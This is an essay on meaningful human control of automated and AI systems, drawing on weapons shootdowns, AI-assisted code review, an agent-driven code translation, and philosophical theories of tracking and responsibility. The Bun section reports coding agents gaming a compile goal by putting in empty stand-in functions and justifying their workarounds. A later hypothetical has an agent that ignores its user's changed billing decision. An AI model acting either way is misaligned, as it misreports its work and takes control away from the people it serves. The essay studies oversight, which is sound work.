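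Their cases include the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer an electronic query to identify itself as friendly, and its track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the Patriot crew launched. Another Patriot battery later locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot took the radar for a threat and destroyed the battery. In early April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

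Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the US Army called "unacceptable". With so few engagements, the figures are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. It is also unclear from these figures how much automation bias contributed. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have trusted the classification too readily, but they also had little time and no reply to their query.

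Patriot crews then had to get specific authorisation from the air force before they fired. According to an account that Bode and Watts quote, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. Requiring human approval gave pilots more protection from their own side, but it removed much of the system's value against missiles.

In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor-M1 missile system, killing all 176 people on board. By the Iranian commander's account, the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. The operator mistook the airliner for one of them, tried to ask his superiors for permission to fire and couldn't get through. He had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. This account comes from the side that fired, so it needs some caution. But Bode and Watts think it suggests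 that the system was in manual mode, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two. If they are right, a person made the fatal decision. He could have identified the aircraft from its speed, its height and its position in a civilian flight corridor, but he had no wider picture of the air traffic and hardly any time.

Bode and Watts draw three conditions from these cases. Operators must understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, they must understand the situation around them, and they must be able to question the system's output and abort. They consider "human error" a poor explanation when the design prevents the operator from meeting these conditions, but the operator usually gets blamed anyway.

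Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, so we can't use their study to estimate how often supervision works. But it does weaken a common argument. Wood and others point to missile defences as autonomous systems that almost nobody objects to. Bode and Watts reply that over decades of using them, governments have come to accept a very small role for the operator as normal, without anyone deciding that it should be. So the fact that few people object to a practice is poor evidence that its operators are in control.

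### Code review under pressure

Software companies have run into the same problem within about a year. Programmers submit their work as *pull requests*, proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before the company adds them to its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. They did so in ten months, by which time the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

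| Measure | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them (before = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that got an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People reviewed more pull requests after the order, even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were 310 after it. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number that nobody reviewed grew much faster, from 11 to about 99.

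Reviewers commented on 39 of the original 100 pull requests and on about 65 of the later 310. There were one and a half times as many reviewers by then, so each commented on almost the same number as before. He and colleagues also found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each person could read only so much code closely and approved the additional work without doing so.

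Good code may need no remarks, so an approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer barely looked. Reviewers also seem to have put some effort into checking the AI's work. Pull requests with the AI label drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

There is no sign yet that thinner review did harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and where developers chose when to start using AI. The study is good evidence that human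 review ran out of capacity, but it can't establish whether the automated reviews made up for the loss.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's work on Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, took this much further. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The job took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner has an interest in the story because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. Willison (2026), an outside developer, checked one part of his account and found signs of the new version in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

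Sumner could not have read it all. He would have had to read about 6,100 lines an hour, more than 100 a minute, to finish the original alone in eleven eight-hour days. If we assume that a careful reader manages 400 lines an hour, the original takes about 1,339 hours, or 33 working weeks. A reader twice as fast would still need at least 16 weeks. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the careful reader would need more than three hours to read one minute's output.

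Sumner did read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a test suite, written in a third language, that checked what the program does regardless of how its code is written. On Linux it made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner accepted the new version only after it passed the whole suite on every platform, with no test deleted or skipped, and after he confirmed that the tests were running. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong.

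In Ashby's terms, the tests made the outcomes coarser, since thousands of ways of writing a function count as the same if the function behaves correctly. They also gave him far more responses than he could have produced by reading the code.

Sumner still watched the process and corrected it. He tried the method on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He couldn't have found every stand-in himself, but he recognised the pattern and changed one instruction that applied to all the agents.

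Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a certain kind of check, but Rust removed both the check and the instruction from the version that users receive, while the developers' own version worked correctly. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. However, the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

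So Sumner had a good deal of control over what the program does where tests cover it, but much less over how the code does it. A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the right result is in almost every case. The engineer rebuilding her billing system could use the same method to compare old invoices with new ones, but it would not help her check a discount scheme that the old system never had.

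### Whether adding a person improves the result

"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

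A little algebra explains why the starting point matters so much. Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. The person overrides a share *o* of its correct answers, wrongly, and puts right a share *c* of its mistakes. Together they are right with probability *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Take a caseworker who puts right 40 percent of the software's mistakes and wrongly overrides 10 percent of its correct answers:

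- If the software alone is right 60 percent of the time, she raises the figure to 70 percent.
- If the software alone is right 95 percent of the time, she lowers it to 87.5 percent.

She is equally skilled in both cases, but the better software gives her more correct answers to spoil and fewer mistakes to fix. To improve the results in that case, she would have to override no more than about 2 percent of the correct answers. The experiments in the meta-analysis are from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so supervisors have probably faced the second case more often.

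Newer research is often about a different question, whether AI helps the person. In a 2025 study that He and colleagues cite, Becker and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent slower with early-2025 AI tools. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half. We can't tell from either result whether the AI would have done better or worse without the developer.

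Research on peer review comes closer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed the criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. Three AI reviewers together picked out most of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made the same specific criticism only about half the time. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 20.9 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for two people and 5.1 percent for a person and an AI. A human reviewer therefore adds points that another AI would probably miss. However, the human reviewers worked alongside the AI and did not supervise it.

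That difference may matter more than the person's skill. Suppose that software misses 10 percent of fraudulent claims and a caseworker working alone misses 40 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent get past both. But suppose she sees the software's verdict first, trusts it, and catches just one in ten of the fraudulent claims it missed. Then 9 percent get through, only one percentage point fewer than with the software alone. The office could get closer to 4 percent by hiding the software's verdict until she has recorded her own. But that would take more of her time, and she may already be falling behind by five claims an hour.

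## Check whether the system responds to human reasons

The welfare office would need to do far less checking if its software already decided claims for the reasons the office would give. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such a system can be under human control even when nobody is operating it. Several later proposals build on their theory of meaningful human control, which starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

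### Guidance control

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action if she has *guidance control* over it. She has guidance control if the process leading to the action is her own and responds to reasons.

A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it lets a person recognise strong reasons and act on them. For example, a woman with agoraphobia might see someone in the street who needs help. She could help safely and recognises that she ought to, but her phobia stops her from leaving the house, so she isn't fully responsible for staying indoors.

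A decision-making process is not a person's own if someone planted it by brainwashing or hidden manipulation, even if it responds well to reasons. A person makes a process her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that her choices affect the world and that other people may judge her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin doesn't respond to reasons, so she can't blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this ownership requirement into tracing, the condition that someone can answer for the outcome.

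Guidance control doesn't require that the person could have brought about a different situation. We imagine other situations only to find out how the actual process works, just as we might call a glass fragile because it would break if it fell.

### Responsibility for actions that have causes

Our genes, upbringing and circumstances influence what we do. *Incompatibilists* think we can't be responsible for actions that such causes explain. Some of them, called libertarians, conclude that people must have a special power to escape these causes. Others conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. *Compatibilists* think people can be responsible for actions that have causes.

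Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose a compatibilist theory largely because the alternatives could leave no human responsible for what a machine decides. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, any decision handed to a machine might seem to fall outside human responsibility. If nobody were ever responsible for anything, human control could not preserve responsibility.

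They also reject the older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume, in which an action is free if it comes from a person's own desires and not from outside force. People with serious mental disorders may act on their own desires without being responsible. The person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on would also pass this test. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is more demanding because it requires that reasons could have changed the action.

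An assessor can check whether a system responds to human reasons without deciding whether people have free will. Someone who thinks that nobody is ever responsible can still want a car to brake for pedestrians and not for shadows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the wider debate, and nothing above shows that compatibilism is true.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes in one person's mind, so applying their theory to machines takes a further step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who think a mind can extend into tools, and they treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act. This is easier to accept for a thermostat than for a capable AI agent. A manager wouldn't usually describe a good employee as part of her own decision-making. However, we can ask whether a system's behaviour depends on the right reasons without deciding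 where anyone's mind ends.

### What would have happened otherwise

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for behaviour to depend on reasons. In their example, a viewer sees Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is champion. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer won. Play later resumes and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that Federer has won this year.

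Nozick's theory explains why. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and her belief must also meet two further conditions:

- If it were not true, she would not believe it.
- If it were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the first of these conditions. If Federer had lost this year, she would still think he had won.

The word "would" matters because, in elementary logic, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. By that standard, "if children are at the target, the sensor reports them" is true of a broken sensor on any day when no children are there. Nozick's conditions depend instead on what the sensor would report if children were there.

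Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond both to the relevant facts, such as whether children are at the target, and to the reasons of the relevant people. If the people at the target were armed men instead of children, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. A drone fails the first requirement if it would hold its fire for children but can't detect them, and the second if it detects them and fires anyway.

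Under the *tracking condition*, a system is under meaningful human control only if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery lie between the people and the effects. A system can do useful work and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a person under the influence of a powerful drug, whose mind causes his actions without rationally controlling them.

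### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classifies new pictures correctly by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background and the husky photographs don't.

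| Photograph | Program's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

To track wolves, the program must label wolves, but not huskies, as "wolf", whatever the background. It labels the ordinary photographs in the top two rows correctly but gets the others wrong. If nobody tests it on a husky in snow, the problem will not show up in its accuracy score.

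The score also depends on where people use the program. If 95 percent of photographs have the usual background, the program is right 95 percent of the time, but at a ski resort it would call every husky a wolf.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that systems based on probabilities can meet the condition, and that people must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. They would expect a care robot, for example, to respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

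### Testing with pairs of cases

The welfare office can test its software for the same fault. Suppose only people with incomes below a certain limit qualify for a benefit, and poorer claimants tend to live in particular districts. The office selects 100 pairs of past claims, each with one claimant whose income is below the limit and one whose income is above it, so the two decisions should differ. They differ in 92 pairs, which looks like good performance.

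The office then enters another 100 claims twice each, changing only the district. The district should not affect the decision, but the decision changes in 60 of the 100 pairs. The software therefore fails the tracking condition, despite its good result on the first test.

These results are compatible because income and district usually change together in past claims. Suppose the software goes by income in 40 percent of cases and by district in the other 60 percent, and that the claimants live in different kinds of district in 87 of the first 100 pairs. In those 87 pairs, the decision changes whichever fact the software uses. In the other 13, it changes only when the software uses income, which happens about 5 times, so the decision changes in about 92 pairs in total.

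If this explanation is right, changing the income but not the district would change the decision in only about 40 of 100 pairs. The office should run this test as well, because it separates the effect of income, which is the relevant fact, from the effect of the district.

The office also needs to test whether the software responds to the office's reasons. It could raise the income limit and see whether decisions near the limit change, or decide to give carers priority and see whether they move up the queue. Software trained on last year's decisions may respond correctly to every fact about a claimant and still apply last year's policy.

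Paired tests can only find faults that someone thinks to look for. If nobody at the office suspects that the software responds to a claimant's spelling, nobody will create pairs that differ in spelling.

### Control without an operator, and for bad ends

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, which may be those of designers, programmers, lawmakers or others rather than the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that a person must decide to begin each attack shortly before it happens. On their account, a car can be under human control even when it ignores its driver. It should follow traffic rules and some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

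People can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't safely deal with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane that cyclists never enter. The car is no more capable, but it no longer encounters situations where it would respond wrongly. Wood's advice to keep an anti-tank weapon away from farmland works the same way.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw stricter conclusions than Wood. In 2018, they thought that the robotic weapons of the time would not be under meaningful control if they began attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They doubted that such weapons could tell civilians from fighters, or adapt to everything on a battlefield that matters morally.

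A system can also meet the tracking condition and do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because she wants a military advantage. They say the weapon tracks the relevant reasons, since it responds to hers. She has meaningful control over it and is to blame for the attack. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

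This is a sensible claim about blame, but it fits awkwardly with their definition. If the "relevant" moral reasons are the ones that ought to guide an attack, the commander's weapon fails the condition. It passes only if they are the reasons she actually has.

### Immediate and distant reasons

Even one driver has many reasons at once. The commuter in the partly automated car turns the wheel to change lanes, changes lanes to pass a lorry, and passes the lorry to get to work on time. She also wants to arrive without hurting anyone.

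Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a *proximity scale* that ranks human reasons by how closely they influence what an automated car does. The most immediate, or *proximal*, reasons concern steering and braking. Plans for the journey are more distant, or *distal*, and society's laws and norms are more distant still. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) explains that distal reasons describe why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal reasons describe how it carries the strategy out.

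The scale allows designers to write rules for conflicts. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give as an example:

1. The car responds to an immediate reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, the car responds to the most immediate.

In their example, a driver called Lucy wants to drive home herself, and her car lets her. Then the car detects an obstruction in the road and finds that she isn't slowing down. Her intention to keep driving straight ahead now conflicts with her more distant aim of getting home safely, so the car takes over.

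The scale helps explain what went wrong when the commuter was reading a message and her car braked too late. The brake pedal still worked, so the car responded to her immediate reasons, but it did not respond to her wish to reach the office without hitting anyone. A car that detected her distraction and slowed down in time would have tracked her reasons better, although she would have done even less of the driving.

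However, a more distant reason isn't always more important. Suppose a driver swerves across a solid white line to avoid a child. Traffic law is a more distant reason than her intention to swerve, so the rule would stop her. A designer could count protecting children as a distant reason too, but then two distant reasons conflict, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim to have settled such cases, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

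### From a condition to a design

Design teams need more specific guidance than an instruction to make a system respond to the relevant reasons. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties to aim for and illustrate them with a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

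The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the automation is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would have the domain cover what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but its proper use is to drive nails. Designers would then restrict the system to this domain, much as some aircraft prevent pilots from giving commands that would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits.

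People and AI also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver thinks the car is in charge and the car's software treats the driver as in charge, neither controls the car. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may understand "teamwork" differently, and the software may use a third definition.

The third property is that people have the ability and authority their responsibility requires. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver may have full authority to take over, but she lacks the ability if the car warns her only at the last second. The fourth property, explicit links between the system's actions and people who are aware of their responsibility, falls under tracing.

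The hiring software shows how these properties relate to the husky problem. It looks for links between applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice and traits such as creativity. The employer trained it on interviews with current employees and on their performance reviews. The employer wants competent staff and hopes to increase diversity, but the software can learn only what the highly rated employees have in common. If they happen to share an accent, the software could rely on accent as the husky classifier relied on snow. To define the domain, the employer would have to write down that accent should not count, and a paired test could then check whether it does.

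Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties by brainstorming across several disciplines, and they don't report testing whether systems with them track reasons better. They regard the properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. They also admit that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people can't quantify most of them and often disagree about where they lie. People therefore have to judge when a system should depart from its domain, and sometimes whether to use it at all.

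Calvert considers the wider organisation around the system. After reviewing work on weapons, driving and healthcare, he proposes nine operating principles, including involving a broad range of stakeholders and building in redundancy. His framework arranges people and institutions by how directly they affect the technology, with the user and any remote supervisor closest, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society.

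His principle on *updating* is useful here because an earlier test result may no longer hold after designers or regulators change a system, or after it learns from experience. The manufacturer of the commuter's car changed its braking software overnight, so evidence from the day before doesn't show how the new version responds to pedestrians.

Calvert concedes that his framework captures tracking less easily than tracing. A diagram can show who is able to influence a system, but someone still has to define the reasons it should follow and check that it follows them.

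### Whose reasons, and in what sense

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, one of Cavalcante Siebert's co-authors, found an ambiguity in the word "reasons". It can refer to *motivating* reasons, for which someone acts, or *normative* reasons, which actually count in favour of an action. The two often coincide, but not always. A driver who wants to change lanes because she thinks the next lane is empty has a motivating reason to move over, but if there is a motorcycle beside her, she has a strong normative reason not to.

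Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's do. An addict has motivating reasons for taking a drug, since she acts on her desires, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

Kozlovski finds this plausible in some cases but not in others. It seems right for an autonomous car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But a gambling addict might tell his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to spend his child's college fund. The reasons against going are overwhelming, yet it is far from clear that the car should refuse. A moral design domain could deal with this by excluding the passenger's choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

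Veluwenkamp also raises a problem for writers who try to find out who is responsible by asking whose reasons the system tracks. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons don't belong to anyone in particular. If the fact that braking would save a life is a reason for the driver, it is equally a reason for the designer and the regulator. So if a car responds to this fact, we still can't tell which of them controls it.

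He sees three possible responses. Defenders of tracking could deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could choose motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could use only tracing to assign responsibility, which he prefers.

An assessor may find it more useful to start from the aims that the relevant people actually have, correct any mistaken beliefs about the facts, and use the law to settle conflicts between their aims. The driver wants to change lanes safely, so a car that tracks her reasons stays where it is until the motorcycle has gone. The gambler isn't mistaken about the casino, so his car takes him there. The neighbour's rights rule out driving over the flower bed. The commander who orders an unlawful attack still controls her weapon on this reading, at least in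 the sense that makes her blameworthy, but the weapon doesn't track the reasons the law imposes. An assessor can then report whose aims the system follows separately from whether those aims are good.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

According to Kozlovski, tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on their overall merits. But even when we know whose reasons count, those reasons often leave more than one choice open, which he calls *reasons underdetermination*.

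He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz about someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. The two careers can't be measured in a common unit, but that doesn't always prevent comparison. We can't measure justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

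Kozlovski's most telling case is a mutiny over unpaid wages. The officer in charge must decide whether to negotiate with the soldiers or punish them, and how severely. Software could give each consideration a weight and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski thinks the precision would be artificial. More information or computing power wouldn't help, because more than one response is reasonable.

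He argues that none of the existing proposals solves this problem. Normative reasons are often the ones that leave a choice open. A moral design domain reduces the number of reasons to consider, but those that remain may still not resolve the matter. He thinks the proximity scale would need a unit of measurement that may not exist. One could reply that the scale only has to rank reasons by distance, which requires no unit. But such a ranking still can't settle the choice between justice and reconciliation.

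However, the tracking condition may not require a single right answer. We could require a system to stay within the range of reasonable choices and to abandon a choice when new reasons rule it out. The officer's software could recommend either negotiation or a mild punishment and still pass, as long as it stopped recommending punishment once informed that the soldiers had not mutinied. A fair paired test would use only changes large enough to settle the decision.

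This weaker condition leaves a gap when a system makes many close decisions. Suppose hiring software makes 1,000 choices between two candidates, and in 300 of them the reasons favour neither. If it always picks the candidate who lives nearer the office in those cases, the employer can defend each choice separately, but together the choices amount to a policy that nobody adopted.

Kozlovski mentions several possible remedies but leaves their development to future research. People could make the standard more precise, for example by defining "best candidate". This makes the choice possible, but the definition is partly arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when reasons run out, people can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. It's hard to see how software could do this for them. A system could also decline to recommend an option, but this would limit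 its usefulness if such cases are common.

Letting the software decline to decide close cases may be practical where they are rare. If only 3 of the welfare office's 20 claims an hour are too close to call, the caseworker has time to decide those herself, although she can't check all 20. This works only if the software can recognise a close case, which the office would have to test separately.

### Control or good behaviour

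A person controls a system only if its behaviour depends on her reasons and doesn't merely match them. A train takes a passenger where she wants to go, but she doesn't control it. If she changed her mind halfway, it would still go to the same station. The train responds to the railway company's reasons, which happen to suit hers.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent with good judgement is responding to its user's reasons or only to good reasons. Suppose an engineer's agent builds a billing system exactly as she would have wished, because it has correctly worked out what makes a good one. She then decides that customers should get weekly bills. If the agent keeps sending monthly bills because monthly billing really is better, it is behaving well, but she does not control it, because it is not responding to her reasons. An assessor who tests the agent only on tasks where it agrees with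 the engineer won't discover this.

A system that tracks a person's aims gives her a kind of power over it, because a change in her aims must be able to change what the system does. She doesn't need a stop button, and she may have to act through a regulator or a software update. But if no such route exists, saying that people control the system means only that it behaves well.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property requires that people can intervene if the system leaves its moral domain. They think a system that completely lacks any one of their properties is not under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't list a power to intervene among their conditions.

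This matters more the longer the system runs. A missile-defence gun fires for only a few seconds, and its crew's aims are unlikely to change in that time, so being able to intervene may add little if the gun already tracks those aims well. But a weapon that searches for hours and can't receive orders will keep responding to the reasons its commander had at launch, even if she has since learned something that would make her stop the attack.

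An assessor can ask how long the system takes to respond when people's reasons change, and how much harm it could do in the meantime. Suppose a city closes a street at noon for a children's festival, but a driverless taxi company updates its maps only at midnight. If 40 taxis an hour normally use the street, the company will send 480 taxis there before the update, and the children's safety will depend on whether each one recognises the barriers.

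## Check whether someone can answer for the outcome

If one of those taxis hit a child, the company could hardly deny responsibility, since it chose to update its maps only at midnight. But some philosophers think autonomous systems will cause harms for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible, because no one had the necessary control or knowledge. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*.

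### Machines that learn

We usually divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, someone who burns down his house while using an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

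Sometimes nobody is at fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle by radio through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

In a second version, the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Any machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors. A lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower, for example, might leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Its maker may be able to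 prove that the average wait will eventually fall to a minimum, but can't predict any particular wait.

Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, so he wants morality and law to deal with the gap. But his examples may prove less than he thinks. The lift's maker couldn't predict that this executive would get stuck on this floor, but could predict that the lift would sometimes leave someone waiting. The maker could also have made it answer every call within five minutes. Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for failing to warn buyers. He says statistical knowledge doesn't solve the wider problem, because it gives no guarantee against errors. Yet we often blame people for taking a known risk, even if they couldn't tell who would get hurt.

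### The argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has recognized that they want to surrender, and perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would immediately face a war-crimes charge.

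Combined with Matthias's point about learning, the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. It is unethical to use a weapon if we typically can't justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can justly hold a person responsible for a death only if they had enough control over the act that caused it, which includes being able to foresee it.
3. The programmers of a weapon that learns can't foresee whom it will attack.
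4. The commander who sends it out can't control whom it attacks.
5. We can't hold the weapon itself responsible, because we can't punish it.
6. There is no one else to hold responsible.
7. Therefore, it is unethical to use the weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, he writes, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, so he objects to weapons that make such deaths typical.

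The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army takes over the risk. More importantly, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for what an autonomous machine later decides would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

A commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and armed forces apply the same rule to their existing autonomous weapons. Sparrow agrees with this rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a future weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the commander's orders will influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander.

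Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. If we built such a machine, we would have to mourn its death as we do a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but aren't mature enough to bear responsibility themselves. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard, 2018) contends that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent assumption. One could ask why a machine's decisions are real enough to excuse the commander but not to make the machine responsible. The comparison with child soldiers is Sparrow's best answer, because we already accept that combination in children.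 It is much less clear that a weapon that matches sensor readings to a description of a tank is anything like a child.

### Which premise each reply denies

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects premise 4. On his definition, a commander controls whether something happens if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave the order and would not happen if she didn't. Unlike the tracking condition, this requires the outcome to depend on her order rather than on anyone's moral reasons.

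By this definition, she does not control whether a drone bombs one particular group of surrendering soldiers, since the same order in a very similar situation might have left them unharmed. But she does control whether people in the area face a risk from the drone. If it makes an unlawful attack on 2 percent of its patrols and she orders 50 patrols, the chance of at least one unlawful attack is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If she orders none, the chance is zero.

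Himmelreich's reply has limits, some of which he states himself. It applies only to commanders who could have decided not to use the weapon. It addresses control but not knowledge, so a commander whose suppliers told her that the figure was 0.1 percent might have an excuse. It also may not give the families what Sparrow thinks we owe them. If two commanders each order one patrol and only one patrol ends in deaths, both took the same risk. Himmelreich explains why both should answer for that risk, but the families want someone to answer for the deaths.

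Champagne and Tonkens (2015) deny premise 2 in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose that someone could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the office, without any other causal link to its actions. This would guarantee the families a person who must explain what happened, and perhaps apologise. But an agreement can't make someone guilty. If a man volunteers to go to prison for his brother's crime, his brother is still the one who committed it.

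Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem. His reply casts doubt on premise 6, because Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time, while a hierarchy can divide responsibility among many people. Simpson and Müller (2016) challenge premise 1 in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, arguing that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about these weapons.

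### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Premise 2 doesn't specify when a person must have had control. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers say his responsibility *traces* back to this choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to that person instead.

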